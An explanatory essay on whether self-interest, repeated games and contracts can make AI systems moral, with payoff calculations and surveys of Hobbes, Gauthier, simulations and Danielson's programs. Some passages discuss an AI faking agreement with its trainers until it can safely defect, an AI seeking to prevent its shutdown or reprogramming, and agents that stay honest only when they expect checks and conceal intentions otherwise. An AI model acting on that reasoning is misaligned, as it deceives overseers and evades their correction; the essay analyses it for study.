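# Teaching machines morality through cooperation and social contracts, and whether self-interest can make them genuinely moral

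## The proposal and the objection to it

One proposal for making machines behave morally is to give them reasons of their own to keep moral rules, instead of only writing the rules into them. Most of these reasons also apply to people, who tend to gain from cooperating and to lose partners or be punished if they cheat. A machine that can reach more of its goals among cooperating partners than among hostile ones has a motive to keep its word even where nobody has programmed it to. The idea comes from a line of moral philosophy that runs from Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century to David Gauthier, who in the 1980s tried to derive morality from rational choice. The main objection, which has roots in Plato, is that such a machine would only act out morality for as long as doing so served its interests.

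Suppose two firms each run a purchasing agent, a program that orders stock and deals with other firms' programs. The two agents exchange figures on what their warehouses hold, and both firms waste less as a result. A programmer could give each agent a rule against sending false figures. Under the proposal, each agent instead sends true figures because doing so serves its own goals, since the other agent would stop sharing if it lied.

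### Rules, examples and reasons

Machine ethics, the study of how artificial systems could make moral decisions and whether they should, mostly uses two methods. Top-down designers start from principles, such as "maximise total wellbeing" or Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and write software that derives the right act from them. These principles are hard to apply to particular cases. A program that maximises wellbeing has to stop counting consequences somewhere, since they have no natural end, and a program with fixed rules has to work out which of the countless facts about a situation are relevant to those rules. Bottom-up designers let the system learn moral patterns from examples or from trial and error. This handles particular cases better, but makes it hard to tell what the system has learned or how it will behave in new situations. Some designers combine the methods by starting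 with a framework of values that the system adapts as it learns.

The AI systems now in wide use learn most of what they know from examples. A language model is trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of a text, and in the process it absorbs much of what people have written about right and wrong. Developers then adjust it by reinforcement learning, which rewards some of a system's actions and not others. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers and mark the better one, and the training makes answers of that kind more likely. The goal is what researchers call alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and conduct fit what people want or what is right.

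Sekatskaya (2026) points out in *Against Coercion* that such training changes how probable various outputs are but puts no hard limits into the program's code. It also rewards outputs that evaluators approve of, though evaluators are seldom experts in ethics and a confident tone can mislead them. She contrasts an elevator, which is safe because of how engineers built it, with a language model, which receives safety instructions as text and has to interpret them.

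Rules and examples address which acts are right, but they don't explain why a system with other goals should care. This question hardly comes up for a warehouse robot, but it does for a system that can weigh a rule against its other goals. Sekatskaya groups the possible answers into three kinds. Developers can force the system to comply, hope that it arrives at human moral values by itself, or offer it terms that it has reason to accept.

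DeLesley Hutchins makes a related argument in the essay *Morality as Cooperation Part I*. Hutchins assumes that people will not be able to fully control artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches or exceeds humans across most kinds of work), and asks whether humans and such systems could settle into stable cooperation even if their goals differ. Hutchins's example is human society, where millions of people cooperate despite conflicting aims. The sequel, *Morality as Cooperation Part II*, describes moral codes as a social contract that agents join voluntarily for the benefits. Human society is an encouraging but imperfect precedent, because its members have roughly similar power and, on Hutchins's own account, inherit social habits from a very long evolution in groups. Hutchins concedes that a morality that emerges this way has no firm guarantees.

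### Contractarianism and contractualism

The philosophical theories behind the proposal treat morality as a kind of agreement, usually a hypothetical one, but differ on what the parties to it are like. Contractarianism, from Hobbes to Gauthier, holds that moral rules are those self-interested agents would agree to because each gains. Self-interest here means an agent's concern for how things go for itself, whatever goals it has for itself. Contractualism, from John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, holds that moral rules are those people could justify to one another as equals. Moehler (2020) complains in *Contractarianism* that philosophers have not used the two names consistently.

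Contractarians do not assume that anyone prefers moral behaviour for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, their main challenge is to show that acting morally would be rational even for people without such preferences. Rawls, by contrast, starts from people who have a moral sense before they make the agreement and already want to cooperate fairly, on terms that others could accept as equals.

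The difference between contractarian and contractualist arguments is large for machines. A contractarian argument requires only that a machine have goals and reason well enough to see that cooperation serves them. The machine must already respect others for a contractualist argument to work, and a designer who could build such a machine would have solved much of the problem of making machines moral before applying the argument.

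The contractarian view's simplicity has a drawback, because a bargain for mutual gain protects only those who have something to offer or can make trouble if left out. Critics have long objected that this excludes animals and severely disabled people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the objection as a serious problem. With a sufficiently capable AI system, humans might be the party with little to offer. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that growing AI capability strips humans of their leverage, so mutual benefit lasts only as long as the AI remains aligned with humans anyway.

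David Hume's position, which Moehler calls conventionalism, falls between the two. Hume's agents are mainly self-interested but have some natural benevolence, and they develop conventions that benefit them all. Over time they come to value the conventions for their own sake, and keeping them becomes second nature. If something similar could happen in a machine, its morality might begin in self-interest but later not depend on it. But Hume was describing creatures that already had some sympathy, and a designer cannot assume that a machine will have any.

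### Hobbes's argument and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Hobbes gave the contractarian argument its classic form in *Leviathan* (1651). Put briefly, it runs as follows.

1. People want to stay alive and to live comfortably. Hobbes took self-interest to be the dominant human motive, though he did not think it the only one.
2. They are roughly equal in the respect that matters here: the weakest can kill the strongest, by trickery or by joining with others.
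3. In the state of nature, which is life without government or enforceable rules, goods are scarce and nobody can count on anybody else's restraint. Striking first then makes sense even for someone who would prefer peace.
4. Since everyone can reason this way, everyone ends up worse off than they would be at peace. Hobbes called such a life "solitary, poore, nasty, brutish, and short".
5. Each person therefore has reason to accept rules against violence and theft if the others accept them too, and to hand enforcement to a sovereign, because promises alone are easy to break.

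These steps don't appeal to compassion or fairness. The only equality they rely on is that the parties can hurt one another, and the argument depends heavily on it. A party that nobody could threaten and that needed nobody's help would have no reason to sign the contract.

Modern writers often model the third and fourth steps as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or defect, which means breaking the cooperative arrangement for one's own gain. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The table shows a standard set of payoffs for the two purchasing agents, who cooperate by sending true figures and defect by sending false ones. The first number in each cell is agent A's payoff and the second is agent B's.

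| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B sends true figures, A gets 3 for honesty and 5 for lying. If B lies, A gets 0 for honesty and 1 for lying. So A does better by lying whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Two agents that reason correctly therefore get 1 each, while two honest agents would have got 3 each.

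A can expect to do better by defecting even if it trusts B to cooperate. If B cooperates with probability *p*, A can expect 3*p* from cooperating and 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 4*p* + 1 from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + *p*, so the more A trusts B, the more A stands to gain by cheating. The exact payoffs matter less than their order (5 > 3 > 1 > 0) and the fact that mutual cooperation yields 6 in total while one-sided exploitation yields 5. Because mutual cooperation has the higher total, the agents cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

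In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) apply the game to humans and future AI systems. They argue that under present law, an AI company would want to switch off or reprogram a system whose goals differ from its own, and the system would want to prevent this. Each side then does best by disabling the other first, though open conflict would badly harm both. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that each side gains more from trading with the other than from defeating it.

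Writing down an agreement does not change the payoffs in the table. Jean Hampton, a philosopher who wrote on Hobbes, turned this into a dilemma, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If greed and fear cause the war in the state of nature, people will still be greedy and afraid after they sign a contract. If the cause is the kind of reasoning in the table, that reasoning will lead them to break the contract, just as it led them not to cooperate without one. Philosophers call this the compliance problem. To solve it, a contractarian must either change the payoffs, for instance with penalties or the prospect of future dealings, or follow Gauthier and argue that it is in an agent's interest to become one that keeps agreements.

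### The two versions of the objection

Even if a contractarian finds a way to make cooperation benefit an agent, an agent that keeps a rule for that reason has no reason to keep it when the benefit stops. Critics charge that self-interest can produce nothing better than performed morality, which is conduct that meets moral standards only because, and only while, the agent expects to benefit. This charge contains two complaints that need separate answers: (a) the agent would do wrong when it could get away with it, and (b) even if it never did wrong, its motive would not be moral.

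Complaint (a) is a prediction about conduct, and a famous early version of it appears in Plato's *Republic*, which Moehler takes as his starting point. Glaucon describes a ring that makes its wearer invisible. He claims that if a moral person and an immoral person each had such a ring, they would soon behave alike, taking whatever they wanted without fear of discovery. The purchasing agent is in a similar position once it learns that the other firm has stopped checking the figures. A lie now brings it 5 instead of 3, and no later loss offsets the gain.

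Sekatskaya makes much the same complaint against training under threat. She imagines a highly intelligent being whose designers tell it to accept their values or be destroyed. She would expect such a being to be mistrustful, and she argues that a capable AI system in that position has an incentive to pretend to agree until it can safely stop. She proposes a contract instead, but a critic can raise a similar objection to that. If the system keeps the contract for its advantages, it will do so only when keeping it is worth more to the system than an undetected breach, and a defender has to show that this will be the case.

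Complaint (b) still applies even if the prediction turns out to be false. Suppose the other firm checks every figure forever, and the purchasing agent never sends a false one. On this view the agent has still done nothing moral, because it considers the other firm's interests only as a means. It lacks genuine moral motivation, which is treating other people's interests, or moral reasons, as counting in themselves. The philosopher Nicholas Southwood sharpens the complaint, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argues that someone who keeps agreements out of self-interest and then breaks one has no reason to feel guilt or remorse, and at most has reason to be angry at themselves for acting irrationally.

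Philosophers dispute whether morality needs such a motive at all. Anita Superson describes a "motive skeptic" who holds that acting morally is enough, and she argues that Gauthier's theory has no answer to this skeptic. Moehler thinks a purely instrumental morality is the only defensible kind where people share no moral outlook but do share an interest in lasting peace. His argument has some force for machines, since nobody knows whether an AI system shares any moral outlook with people, but it assumes that the parties have a common goal and roughly equal power.

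Either complaint can apply to an agent without the other. The constantly checked purchasing agent is reliable but, if (b) is right, still not moral. A person who cares about others but gives in to temptation when alone has the right kind of motive but fails to act on it. Better monitoring could do much to resolve (a) but nothing to resolve (b). Experiments that compare an agent's conduct when observed and unobserved test (a) directly but give only indirect evidence about its motive.

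### Whether an AI system can have interests

The discussion assumes that a machine can have interests. In a minimal sense, this requires only that the system has goals and tends to choose actions that advance them, which is all the payoff table requires. Gauthier's bargainers need not be selfish in the everyday sense. He assumes only that they take no interest in the interests of those they deal with, and a program whose only aim is to keep a warehouse well stocked fits that description. Salib and Goldstein likewise define the systems they discuss by what they can do, without reference to consciousness.

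Sekatskaya goes somewhat further, relying on functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief or a desire because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. In her sense, a system values its own survival if its internal states steer it towards actions that require it to continue existing. Whether AI systems will develop such a drive is disputed. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* discusses Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will instil one, while Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* argues that properly designed systems need not acquire one.

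In a fuller sense, a being has interests if things can go well or badly for it in a way that matters for its own sake. Many philosophers think this requires consciousness. Having such interests bears on whether a being has moral standing, meaning that others owe it duties. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, denies in *¿Tiene Claude derechos?* that AI agents have consciousness or preferences of their own. He is criticising Anthropic, an AI company whose published principles for its model Claude leave open whether Claude has moral standing. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, do not rule out artificial consciousness, but they think current neural networks are unlikely to have it because of their architecture.

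Complaint (a) doesn't depend on whether the system has an inner life, because a system without one could still abandon an agreement that no longer served its goals. The question matters more for what people might owe the machine under a contract. Asking the system is unlikely to settle it. As Suleyman observes, Anthropic trains Claude on a document that discusses Claude's possible moral status, so when Claude expresses the same uncertainty, it may only be repeating its training.

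## Cooperation kept up by future rewards and penalties

The simplest answer to the compliance problem is to leave the agents selfish but attach later consequences to cheating. The two purchasing agents lie because they face no later penalty for it. If they will deal with each other again next week, or other firms will hear about the lie, honesty can become more profitable than lying. Of the routes from self-interest to moral conduct, this one requires the least change to a machine, since its goals and way of reasoning can stay the same. It is also the most open to complaint (a), that the agent would cheat when it could get away with it.

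### When one lie ends cooperation

Suppose the agents exchange figures every week, with no fixed last week. Each sends true figures until the other lies, and then lies forever. Game theorists call this policy a grim trigger. Let T be the payoff for lying to an honest partner (5 in the earlier table), R the payoff when both are honest (3), P the payoff when both lie (1) and S the payoff for being honest with a liar (0). Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight an agent gives to next week's payoff compared with this week's. A low δ can reflect impatience or a high chance that the exchanges will stop. If the exchanges have a 90% chance of continuing each week and the agent values later payoffs as much as present ones, δ is 0.9 and the exchanges last ten weeks on average.

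An honest agent gets R every week, which is worth R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ). An agent that lies gets T once and P in every later week, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. An agent that values next week's payoff at least half as much as this week's has no reason to lie, even though it cares no more about the other firm than before.

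The argument fails if both agents know when their dealings will end. In the last week a lie brings no later penalty, so both will lie. Honesty in the second-last week therefore earns no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week. An agent that knows its operator will replace it tomorrow also faces no later penalty for lying today.

### When lies are hard to detect

So far each lie has come to light at once. Suppose instead that the partner detects a lie only with probability *q*, and that an undetected lie has no consequences. A lie still gains T − R. With probability *q* it costs the agent all later cooperation, which is worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ). Honesty therefore pays when

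*q* ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)/(δ(R − P)).

The threshold is the same for an agent that plans to lie every week until its partner finds out. It falls quickly as the future gains weight:

| Weight on the next week (δ) | Lowest detection probability at which honesty pays |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 |

At δ = 0.9, future cooperation is worth 18 to the agent, so a one-in-nine chance of losing it is enough to cancel a gain of 2 from lying. This partly answers complaint (a), because a selfish agent can be reliable without constant supervision. But if the partner detects only one lie in twenty, the expected loss is 0.9 and the agent should lie every week. The agent's honesty stops altogether when the chance of detection falls below one in nine, rather than declining gradually as detection gets worse.

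Average detection rates can also mislead. Suppose the other firm checks a random 20% of the figures, well above the threshold at δ = 0.9. If the agent learns to tell which figures the firm will check, it faces certain detection if it lies about those and no risk on the rest. So it will send true figures when it expects a check and false ones otherwise, and the firm's checks will never find a lie. Hobbes's Foole and Hume's sensible knave are imagined reasoners who likewise break rules when they expect to get away with it.

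Large temptations are a separate problem, because at δ = 0.9 a single lie that gained the agent more than 18 would be in its interest even if discovery were certain. An agent could therefore be honest in small transactions for years and then cheat on the first large one, without any change in its motives.

Reputation and fines both give an agent more to lose by lying. If the agent deals with five firms each week and one discovery ends cooperation with all of them, the threshold at δ = 0.9 drops from 0.11 to about 0.02. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Bridging Two Realms of Machine Ethics*, note that strategies based on how agents treat third parties can resist exploitation, because they direct dealings towards those who cooperate. This works only if accurate information passes between partners and a program cannot start again under a new name. Fines can make up for poor detection. If one lie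 in twenty is detected, a fine of 22 on top of the lost cooperation would be enough to make honesty worthwhile again.

### Tit for tat and the folk theorem

A grim trigger deters well, but one mistake ends cooperation for good. Tit for tat is more forgiving. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did in the round before. According to Han and Pereira, in *Evolutionary Machine Ethics*, it won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held, in which programs played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against one another.

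Tit for tat never outscores its partner. Over ten rounds with the payoffs above, it gets 9 points against a program that always defects, and the defector gets 14. But two tit-for-tat programs playing together get 30 each, while two defectors get only 10 each. In a tournament with two programs of each kind, each tit-for-tat program finishes with 48 points and each defector with 38. With three defectors and one tit-for-tat program, tit for tat gets 27 and each defector gets 34. So tit for tat does well only when it meets enough other programs that cooperate.

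Forgiveness also weakens the deterrent. A selfish partner can defect, cooperate for one round while tit for tat retaliates, and then defect again, earning 5 and 0 in turn. For steady cooperation to do at least as well, δ must be at least (T − R)/(R − S), or two thirds, compared with one half for the grim trigger. If one of two tit-for-tat programs defects by accident, they keep punishing each other in alternate rounds and average 2.5 instead of 3. Han and Pereira report that a generous version, which sometimes cooperates even after a defection, handles such errors better but not completely.

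The folk theorem is, roughly, that if players are patient enough, a repeated game has a stable arrangement for any attainable set of average payoffs that gives each player more than it could secure on its own. An arrangement is stable if no player gains by departing from it while the others keep to it. A purchasing agent can always secure 1 by lying, so any attainable pair of averages that are both above 1 qualifies.

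That includes some bad arrangements. Suppose agent A sends true figures every week, agent B does so every second week, and any departure from this pattern leads both to lie forever. A averages 1.5 a week and B averages 4. At δ = 0.9, A still does best by keeping to the pattern. In a week when B is honest, A can expect a discounted total of about 15.8 from continuing and 14 from lying. In a week when B lies, A can expect about 14.2 from continuing and 10 from lying too. Permanent lying by both agents is also stable, however patient they are.

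The theorem also covers only the players' payoffs. Two sellers who keep their prices high because each fears the other will retaliate against a discount are cooperating in the game theorist's sense, but their customers pay more. So the prospect of future dealings can explain why selfish agents keep to a rule, but it doesn't guarantee that the rule is fair or good for anyone else.

### Simulated deals, apologies and predictions

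Han, Pereira and their colleagues have simulated what happens when agents can also make deals, apologise and predict one another's behaviour. They use evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population. Each agent follows a fixed strategy but tends to copy agents that score higher, and occasionally switches at random. The researchers then calculate what share of its time the population spends on each strategy.

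Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013), in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, used a population of 100 and a Prisoner's Dilemma that each pair plays only once, so that future dealings could not explain the results. In their main example, cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 2. Some agents, the proposers, pay to arrange a deal before playing. A partner that accepts the deal and then defects owes them compensation, and if the partner refuses, the two don't play. The other agents follow one of four strategies:

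- Cooperators always cooperate.
- Defectors always defect and refuse every deal.
- Fake committers accept deals and then defect.
- Free-riders cooperate if someone else has paid for a deal, and otherwise defect.

When deals cost little to arrange and compensation was high enough, everyone in the population was a proposer most of the time. The cost of arranging a deal had to stay below two thirds of the net gain from cooperation. Above that limit, free-riders took over because they benefited from deals without bearing the cost of arranging them. Asking partners to share the cost tripled the limit. Compensation had to cover roughly the cost of the deal plus the cost of cooperating, and raising it much further made little difference.

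The researchers compared these deals with punishing defectors afterwards. When players gave up little of their payoff to arrange a deal, deals with a compensation of 4 achieved as much cooperation as a punishment of about 14 that took a similar amount of payoff to impose. Punishment worked better when arranging a deal took much more, because it also penalised the free-riders.

These results depend on someone enforcing the compensation, which raises the detection problem again. Han and colleagues consider the case where a cheat pays only with some probability, and conclude that only the average payment matters. If a deal costs 0.25 to arrange, the average payment has to exceed about 1.19, so a nominal compensation of 4 works only if cheats pay at least 30% of the time.

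A similar threshold applies to apologies. In *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015) had agents play about ten rounds on average and sometimes defect by mistake. Without apologies, the most successful agents proposed deals, kept them, and defected for the rest of the game once a partner had broken one. The researchers then let an agent that had defected pay its partner to keep the deal alive. This raised cooperation if the apology cost more than cooperating, and it worked best when the apology also cost less than the full compensation. When apologising cost less than cooperating, fake committers took over. For example, if cooperating costs 1 and an apology costs 0.5, an agent can defect and apologise in every round and come out ahead each time.

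Han and Pereira also describe simulations of guilt, which they represent as a count of an agent's own defections. When the count reaches a threshold, the agent incurs a penalty and changes its behaviour. Agents with this feature lost out to agents without it, unless they made amends only when a defecting partner did too.

An agent that can predict what its partner will do may not need a deal. Han, Santos and colleagues (2015), in *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas*, added a strategy that predicts whether the partner will cooperate. The agent acts on the prediction if its confidence is above a set threshold, and otherwise gives up some payoff to propose a deal. An intermediate threshold worked best, because agents that trusted weak predictions were exploited by cheats, while agents that demanded near certainty lost payoff on deals they didn't need.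 Prediction helped most when proposing a deal greatly reduced the agent's payoff or when compensation was low. If predictions were too inaccurate, free-riders took over again.

The accuracy of the predictions is fixed in this model, so no agent can work at concealing its intentions, although a capable AI system might well do so. Agents can also use predictive ability against others. In related simulations of the repeated game, agents that could recognise intentions prospered partly by exploiting partners that always cooperated.

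Together, the simulations are good evidence that cooperation can spread among agents that copy successful strategies. They are weaker evidence about a single system that reasons about its own situation, because the simulated agents never look for new ways around the rules. A way of cheating that nobody included in the simulations could first appear when the system is already in use.

### A contract that changes the payoffs

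Designers could write a contract that makes cooperation the selfish choice from the start, instead of waiting for it to spread. *Social Contracts for Non-Cooperative Games* (Davoust and Rovatsos, 2020) examines when this is possible. The contract is a scheme of rewards and penalties that changes a game's payoffs, and it must meet three conditions. First, selfish agents playing the changed game must reach an outcome as good, by the chosen moral standard, as the best one in the original game. Second, the scheme may only redistribute what the game produces. Third, every agent must expect to do at least as well under the contract as without it, so that all of them would sign.

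They argue that such a contract exists for every game if the moral standard is total welfare, the sum of the players' payoffs. Their method works for a single game between the purchasing agents.

1. Find what the agents would get without a contract. Both would lie and get 1 each.
2. Find the outcome with the highest total. This is mutual honesty, with 6.
3. Subtract the total without a contract from the highest total. The surplus is 6 − 2 = 4.
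4. Give each agent what it would have got anyway plus an equal share of the surplus. Under mutual honesty each gets 1 + 2 = 3.
5. Divide the total of every other outcome in the same proportions. If one agent lies, the total is 5 and each gets 2.5. If both lie, each gets 1.

| | B is honest | B lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A is honest** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **A lies** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

A liar must now give half of its 5 to the agent it deceived, so A does better by being honest whatever B does. If B is honest, A gets 3 for being honest and 2.5 for lying. If B lies, A gets 2.5 for being honest and 1 for lying.

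The last step doesn't have this effect in every game, although Davoust and Rovatsos claim it does. Take a game in which two agents get 3 each if both choose X, 2 each if both choose Y, and nothing if they choose differently. If they would both choose Y without a contract, the method leaves every payoff as it was, and an agent that expects the other to choose Y should still choose Y. Adding fines can save the theorem, provided the agents are able to pay them. A fine of 3 for choosing Y makes X the better choice whatever the other agent does, and the conditions allow it because they permit a contract to destroy value.

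Davoust and Rovatsos prove that if a moral standard sometimes ranks a lower total payoff above a higher one, then in some games selfish agents will not sign a contract that meets it. Suppose A alone decides between an outcome that gives A 10 and B nothing, and one that gives each of them 4. The second is better by a standard associated with Rawls, which ranks outcomes by how well the worst-off agent does. Without a contract, a selfish A will choose the first, so it will sign only a contract that gives it at least 10. Since the game produces at most 10 in total, this leaves nothing for B.

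They also show that if the agents would otherwise waste part of the possible total, a contract can usually bring some improvement by giving that part to whoever is worst off. But the improvement may be tiny. If the agents would waste only 0.1, the worst-off agent can gain at most 0.1, even if a fair outcome would have been much better for it. Each agent will accept no less under a contract than it could take without one, so the contract preserves any advantage the stronger party already had.

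The positive result also depends on strong assumptions about the agents. They must be able to transfer payoffs to each other, as people do with money, and everyone must know exactly how all the agents would play without the contract. Davoust and Rovatsos think the second assumption is more plausible for software than for people, since programs could show each other their code while negotiating. They also suggest that purely technical mechanisms could enforce short agreements without a ruler.

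Any such mechanism must still identify who lied. If it detects a lie by one of the purchasing agents with probability *q*, a liar facing an honest partner can expect 5 − 2.5*q*, so honesty does at least as well as lying only if *q* is at least 0.8. Larger penalties would lower this threshold. If one lie in nine were detected, the liar would have to hand over 18 for honesty to do as well, which is also what an agent with δ = 0.9 stands to lose when its partner stops cooperating.

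## Agents built to keep agreements

Fines, reputation and the prospect of future dealings change what an agent gains by cheating but not how it chooses. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) instead changes how the agent chooses and leaves the payoffs the same. The agent relies on self-interest only once, to decide what sort of agent to be. From then on it keeps its agreements with cooperative partners, even when breaking one would benefit it more. A purchasing agent of this sort would send true figures even in the last week before its operator replaced it, when future dealings no longer give it a reason to be honest.

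### Gauthier's argument

1. People need moral constraints only where each person's separate pursuit of gain leaves everyone worse off than they could be. In a perfectly competitive market this never happens, so Gauthier calls such a market a morally free zone.
2. Elsewhere, self-interested agents have reason to agree on a joint plan and to bargain over the gains. Each starts by claiming the most it could get and then gives some of it up. Gauthier argues that they would settle on terms that keep the largest concession as small as possible, measured as a proportion of what the conceding agent stood to gain.
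3. A straightforward maximiser, which picks the most profitable act at every choice, will break the agreement as soon as that pays. A constrained maximiser keeps it with those it expects to keep it too, provided it expects to do better that way than if nobody cooperated. It defects against everyone else.
4. Agents can often tell which kind they are dealing with. A straightforward maximiser gains more from each partner it fools, but constrained maximisers that recognise it will not cooperate with it.
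5. If agents are good enough at telling the two kinds apart, constrained maximisers do better overall, and a self-interested agent has reason to become one.
6. If it is rational to have this disposition, it is rational to act on it, including on occasions when defecting would pay more.

MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, describes the ambition as justifying voluntary compliance with moral principles from instrumental rationality alone, meaning from reasoning about how to reach whatever ends one has. McClennen (1988) notes in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* that the case for a cooperative disposition is logically independent of Gauthier's view of what counts as a fair scheme, so the bargaining rule in step 2 is less central than it looks.

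A constrained maximiser behaves differently from a straightforward maximiser that plans for the long term. Both might play tit for tat in a long series of exchanges, but in a round that both sides know to be the last, the straightforward maximiser defects, while the constrained one still cooperates with a partner of its own kind.

Glaucon's ring, which hides its wearer's acts, would make no difference to a constrained maximiser, because such an agent does not cooperate out of fear of discovery. The argument would fail if a ring could hide character, because constrained maximisers could no longer tell whom to trust and straightforward maximisers would find as many partners as anyone else.

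### How well agents must read each other

Gauthier assumes that agents are translucent, meaning that others can detect their dispositions better than by chance but not with certainty. How much better than chance matters a great deal and can be worked out with a short calculation.

We can scale the payoffs so that an agent gets 1 for exploiting a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and 0 for being exploited. Dividing the purchasing agents' payoffs by 5 gives R = 0.6 and P = 0.2. Constrained maximisers make up a share *r* of the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise both defect. When a straightforward maximiser meets a constrained one, it exploits the constrained one with probability *q*, and otherwise both defect.

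A constrained maximiser can then expect

*r*[*p*R + (1 − *p*)P] + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)P = P + *rp*(R − P) − (1 − *r*)*q*P.

On the right-hand side, the second term is what it gains from finding its own kind and the third is what it loses to cheats. A straightforward maximiser can expect

*r*[*q* + (1 − *q*)P] + (1 − *r*)P = P + *rq*(1 − P).

The constrained maximiser does better when *rp*(R − P) exceeds *rq*(1 − P) + (1 − *r*)*q*P. Dividing through by *rq*(R − P) gives

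*p*/*q* > (1 − P)/(R − P) + (1 − *r*)P/(*r*(R − P)).

For the purchasing agents in an evenly split population, the right-hand side is 0.8/0.4 + 0.1/0.2 = 2.5, so constrained maximisers do better than cheats only if they recognise each other more than two and a half times as often as they fall for a cheat. With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, they average 0.34 and the cheats 0.28. If *q* rises to 0.4, they average 0.32 and the cheats 0.36.

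To turn the ratio into an accuracy, suppose every agent judges any partner correctly with the same probability *a*, agents judge independently, and a deal goes ahead only if both accept it. Then *p* = *a*² and *q* = 1 − *a*.

| Share of constrained maximisers (*r*) | Ratio *p*/*q* must exceed | Accuracy must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 2.06 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 77% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 6.5 | 88% |
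| 0.01 | 51.5 | 98% |

So "better than by chance" is too weak a requirement. Agents that judge correctly 60% of the time meet it, but at these payoffs they should still be straightforward maximisers in any population. Constrained maximisers also have trouble getting established, because they need very accurate judgement while they are rare.

The model treats *p* and *q* as given, though a straightforward maximiser has an incentive to raise *q* by appearing to be an agent that keeps agreements. People find this hard to keep up for long because their tone and habits reveal the pretence, but software has no such habits unless someone builds them in.

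Franssen (1994) criticises the comparison on different grounds in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*. He argues that it works for a single actor who enters a population of people who simply follow rules, but not in the same way for two rational actors who face each other, each wondering which disposition the other will choose. Both would choose constrained maximisation only under very demanding assumptions.

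The numbers above show where the trouble comes from. With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, two agents choosing their dispositions face this game:

| | B constrained | B straightforward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A constrained** | 0.52, 0.52 | 0.16, 0.36 |
| **A straightforward** | 0.36, 0.16 | 0.20, 0.20 |

This is now a stag hunt rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates the stag hunt with two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each should go for the stag if the other will, and for the hare if the other won't. In the same way, A should become a constrained maximiser only if it thinks B is more than 20% likely to do the same. That improves on a game in which cooperating is never the better choice, but two wary reasoners can still end up as straightforward maximisers without either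 making a mistake.

Franssen's objection seems to me hard to answer when people choose their characters at the same time. It is less of a problem for an engineer who releases one new agent among many programs already in use, because those programs are rule-followers in the relevant sense and the engineer can estimate *r* by observing them.

### Danielson's robots

The philosopher Peter Danielson turned Gauthier's idea into runnable code. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), he wrote players for the Prisoner's Dilemma as short computer programs, mostly in Prolog, and entered them in tournaments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a player can contain lines that let other programs read and execute it. This makes an agent's disposition as visible as possible. The disposition is also now an algorithm, rather than an intention the agent might drop.

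When programs can see how their partners decide, they may be unable to reach a decision. If one program copies its partner's move and the other does the opposite of its partner's move, no pair of moves satisfies both. If both programs copy, two pairs of moves would satisfy them, and nothing determines which pair they choose. And if each program runs the other to find out what it will do, the first starts the second, which starts the first again, and neither ever moves. Nigel Howard, who studied conditional strategies before Danielson, avoided the problem by ranking the strategies in levels and letting a player respond only to those at the level below. Danielson let any program meet any other, so he had to build versions that could at least reach a decision against copies of themselves.

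Danielson's two most successful agents differ by a single test. The constrained maximiser, taken from Gauthier, cooperates if its partner would cooperate in return, and otherwise defects. Danielson's own reciprocal cooperator also checks whether the partner would defect in response to defection, and cooperates only if the partner's cooperation depends on its own.

The second test matters when the partner is an unconditional cooperator, which cooperates whatever happens, but it makes no difference against most other opponents. The constrained maximiser cooperates with the unconditional cooperator, while the reciprocal cooperator loses nothing by defecting and so takes the larger payoff. A small tournament with the payoffs from the purchasing agents shows the result. Each program plays once against every type, including a copy of itself.

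| Program | vs unconditional cooperator | vs unconditional defector | vs constrained maximiser | vs reciprocal cooperator | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Unconditional defector | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Constrained maximiser | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

The winner's entire lead comes from the unconditional cooperator. Without that program, the two conditional agents tie at 7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cautions about the word "successful" because any two programs can meet, so there is no complete list of opponents to test against, and Danielson's agents cannot be coherently paired with every opponent.

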